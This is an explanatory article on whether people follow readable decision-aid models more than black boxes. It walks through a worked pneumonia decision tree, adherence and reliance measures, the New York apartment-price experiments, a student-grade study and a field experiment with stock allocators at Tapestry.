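# Do people follow transparent models more than opaque ones?

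## What it means to follow a transparent model

A decision aid is a model that gives a person a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Doctors use such models when deciding whom to admit to hospital, judges when deciding whom to release before trial, and retailers when deciding how much stock to send to each shop. Some of these models are simple enough for the user to read from start to finish. According to MIT Sloan, researchers have usually assumed that people are more likely to trust models they can read.

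A small invented example shows what is at stake. A hospital wants help deciding which pneumonia patients to admit and which to send home with antibiotics. Its model consists of three questions:

1. Is the patient's systolic blood pressure below 100? If yes, admit. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is the patient 65 or older? If no, send home. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Does the patient live alone? If yes, admit. If no, send home.

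This model is a decision tree, which has a sequence of questions about a case and a recommendation at the end of each path. For a 71-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 124, the answer to question 1 is no and the answer to question 2 is yes. She lives alone, so the recommendation is to admit her.

The doctor sends her home anyway. Her daughter, a nurse, arrived that morning and is staying for two weeks.

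The doctor could see that the recommendation depended on question 3. If the patient had shared a flat with someone, the tree would have recommended sending her home. The doctor could also see that the tree didn't account for a visiting daughter, and that this new fact bore on the step that decided the case. If the doctor had instead used a model that takes forty inputs and prints "admit, 82%", the doctor would still know about the daughter, but couldn't tell from the screen whether the 82% came from living alone or from something in the blood test, or whether the daughter's visit would lower it to 79% or to 30%. The doctor might override the model on a hunch, or might admit the patient in case the model has picked up something real.

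### Readable models and explained ones

Adherence is how closely a person's final decision matches the model's recommendation when the person is free to depart from it. An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation.

A model is transparent if a person can read every step from its inputs to its output. The admission tree is transparent, as are short linear formulas and points scores. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a points score for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Age and past arrests add up to between −1 and 4 points, and a table converts the total into a risk between 11.9% and 95.3%. A generalised additive model (GAM) also sums a separate effect for each input, but each effect can be a curve that the user looks up on a plot.

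An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings the user can't see or can't follow. A deep neural network is too complicated for anyone to follow, whereas COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a trade secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks users could follow COMPAS if its owner published it. So opacity depends partly on what the user is shown. The admission tree would be opaque to a doctor who saw only the word "admit".

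People often confuse after-the-fact explanations with transparency. Suppose the forty-input model prints "main factors: age, lives alone" under its 82%. A second method produced that line by approximating the model, and the doctor still hasn't read the model itself. (Most research called "interpretability" now concerns explaining deep neural networks, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the term that scope.) Rudin's objection is close to a logical one. If the explanation matched the original model everywhere, the hospital could use it in place of the original. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten.

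Two models can produce the same outputs from different inputs, so an explanation model that matches a black box's predictions may not show how the black box made them. Rudin gives the example of a black box that predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions using race. The explanation would then give race as the reason for a defendant's prediction, even though the black box didn't use race.

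Rudin argues that if a transparent risk score ignored the seriousness of the current crime, as COMPAS does, a judge could see this at once and allow for it. Short models also leave less room for clerical error. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if 1% of entries had typing errors, roughly 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake, against 3% for a form with three answers. Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

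Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe several authors who dispute this last point, arguing that making medical AI more interpretable will probably make it less accurate. The two sides partly have different kinds of data in mind. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured records with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. The claim therefore suits a decision like the pneumonia one, but may not suit one based on a chest scan.

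Rudin argues that readable models are better to have, but gives no evidence about whether people follow them more.

### When a tree stops being readable

A tree isn't necessarily easy to read. Each of its leaves, or end points, amounts to one rule (*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, 2025). The admission tree has four leaves. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), an algorithm fitted a tree with 19 leaves to heart-disease records, and its accuracy was 90.9%.

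In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) measured what makes a tree hard to follow. They asked 69 people, mostly students and researchers in computing, up to 98 questions about trees that sorted animals into classes such as bird and reptile. They chose animals so that nobody would struggle with the subject matter. Across 11 trees, people's ratings of how hard the whole tree was correlated 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with the length of the longest path.

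For any single question, though, difficulty depended most on how far down the tree the reader had to go to answer it. A big tree can be easy to follow for a patient whose path ends at the first branch. Respondents much preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text, and checking a negated statement slowed them down more than extra leaves or extra depth did.

In the survey, people got 97.6% of answers right when they only had to run a case through a tree. They got 87.7% right when they had to say which facts about the case would need to change for the tree to give a different answer. The doctor with the 71-year-old patient was doing this harder task. A user may therefore run a tree correctly but still misjudge what would change its answer, which they need to know to override it sensibly. The survey didn't give participants any advice to accept or reject, and its trees had at most 11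 leaves, so its results don't show how a doctor would handle a tree with 19.

### Measuring adherence

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI. Eight used this measure, and eight used the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people changed after seeing the advice.

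In other experiments, people choose only once whether to use the model. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people use MBA students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Before ten paid forecasts, each participant chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would count for all ten. Some had first seen the model's 15 practice forecasts alongside the true answers.

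The model's forecasts correlated 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model work, including its mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't. This happened in all four studies that varied what people saw, and in three of them it held clearly even among people who had just seen the model outperform the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no experience of it and 2.49 among those who had seen it work. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

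Dietvorst and colleagues gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to use a model even when it predicts better than they do. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), however, also cites a 2019 study in which Logg and colleagues found the reverse, "algorithm appreciation", when people estimated numbers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied considerably with the setting. MIT Sloan reports that another analysis, which pooled more than 160 studies, found that people favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for a personal touch.

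A more important limit here is that the model in the 2015 experiments was a black box to participants. They learned that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model from the records of hundreds of past students, but the published procedure doesn't mention showing them its formula. The experiments therefore don't show whether participants would have lost confidence as quickly in a model they could read.

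When the recommendation is a number, researchers can measure the distance between the person's final estimate and the model's. Or they can collect an estimate before the person sees the model's and compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days, sees a model's estimate of 10, and settles on 7. The weight of advice is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5, meaning the doctor moved halfway to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means the doctor didn't move, and 1 means the doctor adopted the model's estimate. A colleague starts at 9 days, sees the same estimate, and stays at 9. Judged by distance, the colleague seems to follow the model more closely, ending 1 day away instead of 3, but the colleague's weight of advice is 0 because the estimate didn't change their answer.

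The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, and when the two are close, a small change in the final estimate can change the ratio a lot. If the model's estimate were 10 and the colleague had gone from 9 to 11, the weight of advice would be 2.

### Agreement without influence

The colleague's case is an example of a general problem. People agree with a model either because its advice changed their minds or because they already thought the same thing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that when a person's first decision already matches the advice, nobody can infer from the final decision that the person relied on it.

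Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, sort decisions by what the person would do with the recommendation on view and what the same person would do without it. That gives four classes. With made-up numbers for 100 pneumonia patients, they might look like this:

| Class of decision | Matches the recommendation if hidden | Matches it if shown | Patients |
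|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Yes | Yes | 68 |
| Yielding | No | Yes | 12 |
| Contrarian | Yes | No | 2 |
| Never aligned | No | No | 18 |

The agreement rate with the tree on view is 68 + 12 = 80%, but this overstates the tree's influence, because the doctor would have made the recommended decision for 70 of these patients without seeing it. After seeing the tree, the doctor switched to the recommended decision in 12 cases, the yielding ones, and switched away from it in 2.

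Nobody can observe both columns for the same patient at the same moment. One alternative is to show the recommendation for a random half of patients and compare agreement rates between the halves. The difference here would be 80 − 70 = 10 points, which is the share of yielding decisions minus the share of contrarian ones. This equals the yielding share only if there are no contrarian decisions, which Wang and Baiocchi assume when they estimate effects on the yielding cases. The assumption looks a little risky for a readable model, because a doctor who was going to admit a patient might find the tree's reason for admitting silly and reconsider.

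The other way is to ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. This is convenient, but it makes people commit to an answer that a busy doctor wouldn't normally write down, and they may then stick to it.

Changes over time complicate both methods. A doctor may respond differently to the decision tree after using it a hundred times, and could start deferring to it after months of not doing so. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined such changes.

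Agreement rates can still be used to compare transparent models with opaque ones. If an experimenter gives two randomly chosen groups the same cases and the same recommendations, and only one group can read the model, the agreement that would have happened anyway should be about equal in both groups, so it shouldn't affect the difference between them. But if the groups get different models with different recommendations, it may affect the difference, because one model's recommendations may happen to match what people already think.

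### Following a model when it is right

Whether the doctor should have sent the 71-year-old home is a different question from whether the doctor followed the tree. Appropriate reliance means following recommendations that are right and overriding those that are wrong. For a yes-or-no decision there are four possibilities:

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
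| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Adherence is the sum of the left-hand column. It counts how often a doctor follows the model, whether the model is right or wrong, so two doctors with the same adherence can make very different numbers of correct decisions. Suppose a model is right for 80 patients out of 100, and two doctors each follow it 80 times. The first follows 72 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones. She overrides the other 12 wrong ones, which gives her 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. The second follows 60 of the right recommendations and all 20 of the wrong ones, and makes 60 correct decisions. Following the model every time would give 80, so the first doctor's overrides added 4 correct decisions and the second's lost 20.

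The table still has the weakness of the agreement rate, because a doctor who follows a right recommendation may have reached the same decision without it. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter pair of measures that includes only cases where the person's first decision and the advice disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first decision when it was right and the advice was wrong. The pair came into use only in 2023, and ten of the 22 studies in the review report relative AI reliance.

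### Why reading the model might help, or hurt

People might follow transparent models more because seeing the reasons for a recommendation can remove some of their doubts about it. For example, a doctor who can see that a model recommended admitting a patient because of low blood pressure doesn't have to wonder about the reason. People often find algorithmic decisions hard to understand even when those decisions lead to better outcomes, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) treats this as one source of the aversion. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes decision aids that organisations install and staff then largely ignore, and says that researchers hoped explanations would remove the unwarranted part of this distrust.

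Readability also lets people check the model's reasoning against their own. Miller notes that someone using a decision aid is making two judgements at once, one about the patient and one about whether the tool's reasoning is sound. With the tree on view, the doctor can make the latter by comparison: would I have asked about blood pressure first? Would I have cared whether she lives alone? Perhaps the doctor forgot to ask about home at all, sees question 3, and changes course. (Sharing someone's reasons and sharing their conclusion can come apart, as Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found with chatbot advice on moral dilemmas.)

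*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review by Burton and colleagues that lists five causes of algorithm aversion. These include "cognitive compatibility", roughly the fit between how the model works and how the user thinks, and a lack of perceived control. Researchers have tried to give users that control in two ways. Output control lets users change the model's prediction after it is made, while customisation lets them change the model itself beforehand, for instance its inputs, weights or tree structure.

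People may be less likely to follow a transparent model because they can argue with a rule they can see. Suppose the next patient is 64, frail, and lives alone, with a blood pressure of 104. The tree sends her home. If a black box gave the same advice, the doctor would have no specific reasoning to dispute. With the tree, the doctor can see that she missed the cutoffs for admission by five points of blood pressure and one year of age. The age cutoff is 65 only because that number worked best in old records, which won't satisfy a doctor looking at a frail woman of 64. The doctor may also notice that none of the three questions concerns oxygen levels. MIT Sloan makes the corresponding point that a model people can't read is harder to question. The effect would probably be strongest among people who know the subject well, since they can raise the most objections.

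Both arguments can be true of the same doctor. Reading the tree can settle a doubt about one patient and raise one about the next, and total adherence goes up or down depending on which happens more often. Total adherence also doesn't show whether the doctor's objections were sound. The tree didn't include the visiting daughter, but the frail 64-year-old might have done well at home, in which case that objection was wrong.

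## House-price experiments: the same model shown or hidden

Two different models usually give different predictions, so it is hard to tell whether people follow one more because they can read it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), avoided this problem by giving everyone the same predictions and varying only what they could see of the model. They recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick a hypothesis to suit the results.

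### One price, four screens

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They also saw a price from a linear regression. The short version of the regression uses two of the eight facts:

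price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, the model predicts 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. Participants saw $1,000,000 because the researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

The long version uses all eight facts. The researchers left the weights for bathrooms and square feet unchanged and fitted weights for the other six. They then chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Each version explains 82% of the variance in sale prices.

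This gave four groups. Half the participants heard that the model used two inputs and half that it used eight. Within each half, some saw the formula with its weights and others saw a black box. A fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model all received the same predictions, so if one group followed the model more closely than another, it wasn't because its advice was better or closer to what people already thought. This also means the experiments leave out a common reason for using a complicated model, which is that it may predict better.

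### Ordinary apartments

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 per group, who each received a flat $2.50. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true sale price after each one, then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The table shows the average errors and distances for the first ten new apartments, which had ordinary layouts.

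| Group | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, 2 inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Transparent, 8 inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, 2 inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, 8 inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

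The first column shows that people guessed the model's price much better when they could see the short formula than when they couldn't. People who could see the long formula were worse at guessing the price than people who saw a black box.

The middle column shows adherence. The distance was $155,000 for the transparent two-input model and $151,000 for the eight-input black box, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.5). The researchers had predicted that people would follow the transparent model more closely.

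That comparison changes both the number of inputs and whether people can see inside the model. With the number of inputs held fixed, people ended up further from the transparent model than from the hidden one ($155,000 versus $144,000 with two inputs, and $164,000 versus $151,000 with eight). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report no significant differences in adherence among the four groups, but an analysis in their appendix gives p = 0.016 for visibility alone. The gap is about $12,000 on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average, or 1%, so it deserves little weight.

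People shown the short formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than those given the eight-input black box, but they followed the predictions no more closely. Nearly everyone would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more. The two-input model's average error on these ten apartments was about $178,000, well below that of any group.

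A second experiment tested whether confusion about Manhattan prices explained the first results. The researchers divided the prices by ten, to bring them near the American median, and recruited 750 new participants. People shown the short formula again guessed the model's price most accurately, with an average error of $12,000, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. But they again followed the model no more closely than people shown the eight-input black box did (p = 0.63). The difference in stated confidence didn't reappear.

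### Too many bathrooms

The last two apartments in each experiment tested whether people could catch a large mistake by the model. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. In a 2018 preprint of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues say the mistake occurs because the model leaves out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

One of the two, apartment 12, was made up. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With a single bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at $816,000. The other, apartment 11, was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-input model priced it at $1,190,000.

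A person who can read the formula can see that the two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of the price, and can ask whether anybody would pay that much for them. The researchers expected seeing the formula to help, although their registered hypothesis allowed for a difference in either direction.

The opposite happened with apartment 12. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price of $1.5 million than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), with group averages ranging from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The second experiment gave the same result (p < 0.001). The effect isn't large, with visibility accounting for a little under 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the model in the first experiment and about 3% in the second.

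The results for apartment 11 were more mixed. People who saw a formula didn't stay significantly closer to the model's price in either experiment, but their estimates were further from the true sale price. Both can be true because the distance measure ignores direction. A guess $100,000 above the model's price is as far from it as a guess $100,000 below, but the higher guess is less accurate for this apartment. People with no model made the most accurate estimates.

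Seeing the formula made people follow the model more on apartment 12, where following it hurt, but not on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped.

### Estimates made before seeing the model

The third experiment used weight of advice, which requires people to make an estimate before they see the model's. In a small pilot, the researchers asked for a first estimate and a revised one for each apartment in turn. People with the short formula began making first estimates that were already close to the model's, apparently because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying them unprompted. Weight of advice would miss this influence because it measures only how far people move from their first estimate toward the model's.

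The main version therefore collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning any model. It had 1,000 participants, each paid $1.50. Average weight of advice was 0.64 for both transparent models, 0.55 for the two-input black box and 0.60 for the eight-input one. The planned comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, was not significant (p = 0.2), and the paper reports this result as confirming the first two experiments.

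Here too, the appendix gives a slightly different result for visibility alone. People gave the transparent models more weight (p = 0.001), and their final estimates were closer to the model's price (p = 0.04). In the first experiment, the small difference went the other way. Most likely, seeing the formula has little effect on how closely people follow the model in ordinary cases, and the direction of that effect depends on the procedure. These results don't support the claim that it has exactly no effect.

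A fifth group saw the eight-input black box labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model". Their weight of advice was 0.61, and the label made no detectable difference.

The earlier difficulty with correcting large mistakes did not appear in this experiment. People who could see the model's formula corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment about as well as everyone else did (p = 0.85).

### Information overload

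Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the third experiment came out differently. One is information overload, by which they mean that the formula draws attention away from the apartment, not that the arithmetic strains people's memory. People who see the formula have more to look at, so they may be less likely to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In the third experiment, people had already studied each apartment without the formula, so they had a chance to notice the bathrooms.

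The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's price. Those with the short formula had guessed the model's price accurately, so the figure they saw for apartment 12 was far too high. Those with a black box seem to have assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they had guessed lower and saw a better figure. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead.

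The fourth experiment was designed to separate the two. It had 800 participants, paid $1.00 each, and used only the two-input model. Nobody had to guess the model's price, which removed that anchor. Half the participants saw a message when an apartment had an unusual layout, pointing it out as a possible outlier. Besides the 726-square-foot apartment, there was now an even stranger one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These were the average estimates:

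| Apartment | Transparent, no message | Black box, no message | Transparent, message | Black box, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the message, people who saw the formula estimated $110,000 more than people who didn't, for both apartments (p < 0.001). Nobody had made a guess beforehand, so anchoring on one can't explain this difference. With the message, both groups gave lower estimates, and the difference was no longer significant for either apartment.

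This supports the overload account, though less firmly for the smaller apartment. The planned tests compared transparent and black-box models separately with and without the message, so they didn't directly test whether the message changed the difference between them. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that it did for the 726-square-foot apartment, where the difference fell from $110,000 to nothing. For the smaller apartment it fell from $110,000 to $50,000, which could easily be noise.

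Overload could also explain the poor results with the long formula. In the first two experiments, people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's price, followed the model least on ordinary apartments, and made the least accurate estimates. The differences in accuracy were small, though. The largest gap between any two groups with a model was about 1% of the average price in the first experiment and 3% in the second. If overload were the full explanation, people should also have been clearly worse at catching mistakes with the long formula than with the short one. They weren't, which is partly why the fourth experiment used only the short one. It also seems unlikely that the short formula overwhelmed people, since it involved only two multiplications and a subtraction.

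Alternatively, the formula may work as a justification. Someone who reads "bathrooms: 3 × $350,000" sees a reason for a high price and may stop looking for reasons against it. The outlier message would help in that case too, by giving people a reason to doubt. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't track where people looked or ask them to think aloud.

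The long formula may have had a different problem. It gives total rooms a negative weight to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, so an extra room lowers the predicted price. According to the paper, participants may have taken this for an error and followed the model less. If so, they objected to the formula as the doctor objected to the age cutoff, but in this case the formula was right.

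Based on the overload account, the paper suggests flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the formula until they ask for it.

### Predicting students' grades

*Are you sure?* (Burkart, Robert and Huber, 2020) compared a readable model with a black box and with explanations of that black box. The 80 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, predicted the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students, on a scale from 0 to 20, from 14 facts such as study time, absences and past failures. Each participant predicted five grades. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. They earned up to 200 points per estimate, worth one cent each, and lost points for inaccuracy.

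There were four groups of 20. One received advice from a linear regression, with the characteristics that raised the predicted grade in green, those that lowered it in red, and those with no significant effect in grey. The other three received advice from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and is too large for anyone to follow. One saw only the predicted grade. Another also saw a local explanation, which marked the characteristics that mattered most for the individual student. The last saw a global explanation, which gave three representative students and the reasons for their predictions. Both are after-the-fact explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the forest's behaviour around particular cases.

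| Advice | Weight of advice | Error of first estimate | Error of final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable regression | 0.59 | 6.48 | 5.12 |
| Forest, unexplained | 0.42 | 6.32 | 4.51 |
| Forest, local explanation | 0.56 | 6.01 | 3.70 |
| Forest, global explanation | 0.55 | 6.12 | 3.93 |

People gave the readable regression no more weight than the explained forests, but clearly more than the unexplained black-box forest (0.59 against 0.42). Burkart and colleagues report that difference as significant. It amounts to about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small to medium. Their stated main finding is that people didn't use the readable model more than the black box or its explained versions, but their figures support this only for the explained versions.

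The readable regression was also less accurate than the forest, with an average error of 4.64 points compared with 2.90, and participants knew the figure for the model they were using. The regression group moved further towards its model's advice than the group with the unexplained forest, which moved least of all. But the regression group's final estimates had the largest errors of any group.

There are reasons to be careful with the 0.42. The instructions told the forest groups that people sometimes treat such models as black boxes and that nobody can say with certainty how a prediction came about. The other forest groups then received explanations that could offset this warning, but the third group received only the warning. That could lower trust in a way that simply not showing a formula wouldn't. The groups are also very small. The authors describe their data as 400 observations, but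 each person supplied five. If their tests treated these as independent, the p-values are too low.

The readable model isn't quite transparent in the strict sense either. Its colours show whether each characteristic raises or lowers the grade, but a reader couldn't calculate the grade from the colours alone, as they could with the New York formula.

### Beyond online house-hunters

The participants in both studies were members of the public working online for a few dollars. A bad estimate hurt nobody, and in the apartment experiments it didn't reduce their pay. A doctor is accountable for overriding a model and knows far more about pneumonia than most Mechanical Turk workers know about property on the Upper West Side. These experiments don't show whether professional knowledge would make the three bathrooms immediately obvious or lead to more objections to the formula.

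The models were linear, so they added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many there were, and could give a tiny apartment an absurdly high price. A decision tree normally predicts the average price of past sales that ended up in the same leaf, so it couldn't reach an absurd price by adding up bathrooms. It would make other errors, such as pricing a peculiar apartment like a normal one of the same size. The display would also differ, because a reader would follow one path through the tree instead of looking at eight weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues name decision trees among the models that might give different results.

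Both studies are also fairly old. The apartment experiments were complete by 2018, and people have had much more practice with machine advice since then. The data and code are online, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026.

The closest follow-up, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter's *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of models that priced Airbnb listings and asked which would be more accurate. Participants saw bar charts of the most important inputs, between 1 and 19 of them, and the number of inputs had no detectable effect on choosing correctly. With one version of the data, people who saw the weights of a simple linear model chose correctly 47% of the time, against 60% for people who saw random weights. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people shown random weights relied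 instead on the error figures, which were also displayed. The study tested whether readable weights help people judge a model, but didn't measure whether people follow it.

Newer studies of prices mostly use other displays. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) uses Dutch house prices, but its model is a random forest with after-the-fact explanations. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), a study of house valuation, less technical participants struggled to understand the factors in a linear regression, which is consistent with the trouble people had with the eight-input formula. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a 2025 experiment on bike rentals, found no significant difference in accuracy between people with a visible model and people with a hidden one.

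The nearest recent parallel is a study of used-car prices. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gave 240 people price advice from a system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two parts. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its parts agreed, so agreement didn't indicate accuracy. People who saw the parts agree followed the advice more, even when it was wrong, while seeing them disagree didn't change decisions. The system as a whole remained opaque, so the study didn't test a readable model, but its display also increased adherence without helping people find errors.

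Research on automation is more favourable to transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that people who saw more of the reasons behind an aid's advice used it more accurately and decided faster. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a meta-analysis in which transparency increased both reliance on automation and the accuracy of people working with it. In their first experiment, 72 students steered a simulated ship with an aid that recommended turns, and were told beforehand that the aid took the collision rules into account. They accepted 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, which went against those rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid had ignored the rules. They also accepted less of its wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%. Both the aid and the instructions differed between the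 two studies, so the gain can't be attributed to transparency alone. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 56 students to see or not see the aid's confidence in each recommendation, and acceptance was about the same in both groups, at 75% and 72%.

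## A fashion company: stock allocators with two models

Tapestry, a New York company whose brands include Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop loses sales if they send it too few handbags, and if they send too many, it is left with bags that another shop could have sold. Allocators do this for a living, unlike the online participants who guessed apartment prices.

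DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues ran a field experiment at the company with two models, one readable and one not (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, 2022). Allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't read.

### A three-week average and a neural network

The readable model was a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales, meaning an average that counts some weeks more heavily than others. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for last week, 0.3 for the week before and 0.2 for the week before that, and a shop has sold 8, 5 and 3 of a certain handbag. (These numbers are invented.) The forecast is

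0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.1

so the model recommends stocking about six. The allocator can check this on paper. She can also see that the forecast would have been 4.1 if the shop had sold 4 bags last week instead of 8.

The other model used sales from the last 16 weeks and information such as promotions and holidays. It learned patterns from this data instead of following a rule someone had written. Altintas and colleagues, whose experiment comes later in this section, identify it as a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. They add that Tapestry was replacing the moving average with this network at the time, so the readable model was also the older one.

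In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown reports that allocators made half of their decisions with each model. Both models gave recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgements. This helps distinguish influence from mere agreement, since an allocator who accepts such a recommendation has changed her mind.

Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer units sold and lower revenue. Neither Brown's article nor the working paper's abstract gives the size of any of these effects, so it's unclear whether they were large enough to matter to a retailer. Both also omit the number of decisions and the definition of acceptance. The definition matters because sending five bags when the model recommends six could count as an override or as close adherence. The study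 dates from October 2022 and doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal.

### What the allocators said

DeStefano and colleagues found the result puzzling, so they looked for reasons in 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They came up with two possible explanations.

The researchers call one explanation overconfident troubleshooting, meaning that a person rejects a recommendation from a readable model because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. Brown reports that when the moving average produced a surprising number, allocators tried to work out why, and often made up a story linking the inputs to the output. An allocator who thinks six handbags is too many might notice that the shop sold eight last week, decide that a coach party must have come in, and send three instead.

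She may be right about the coach party. But one shop's weekly sales of one handbag jump around for no particular reason, and it's easy to think of a story for almost any jump. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites an earlier experiment that found the same habit. MBA and PhD students forecasting artificial sales series extrapolated from random noise, and they were slower than a standard smoothing formula to detect a real change in the level.

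Allocators had much less information from which to construct an explanation for the neural network's number. An allocator might dislike the number, but she couldn't trace it to last week's figure of 8.

Altintas and colleagues describe the interviews a little differently, saying that managers used what they could see of the model to confirm opinions they already held. This differs slightly from overrating one's understanding, because an allocator could be modest about her grasp of handbag demand and still look for an excuse to keep her original number. One way to tell the two apart would be to record her number before she sees the model's. If she starts and ends at three, she may just be defending her hunch, but if she moves to four because she has recalculated the average without the coach party, she is troubleshooting.

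The other idea is social proof, the tendency to take guidance from what other people do when a situation is unclear. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the neural network. DeStefano et al. suggest that this may have reassured allocators who were very uncertain about demand, because these colleagues had the same knowledge and experience as they did. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of allocators being unable to interrogate the network and knowing that their peers had worked on it.

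Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the result, by interviewing a small group of people at one company. Interviews like these are good for finding possible explanations but much worse for estimating how much each one contributed.

### Too many differences at once

The two models differed in several ways besides readability, and any of these differences could have affected acceptance.

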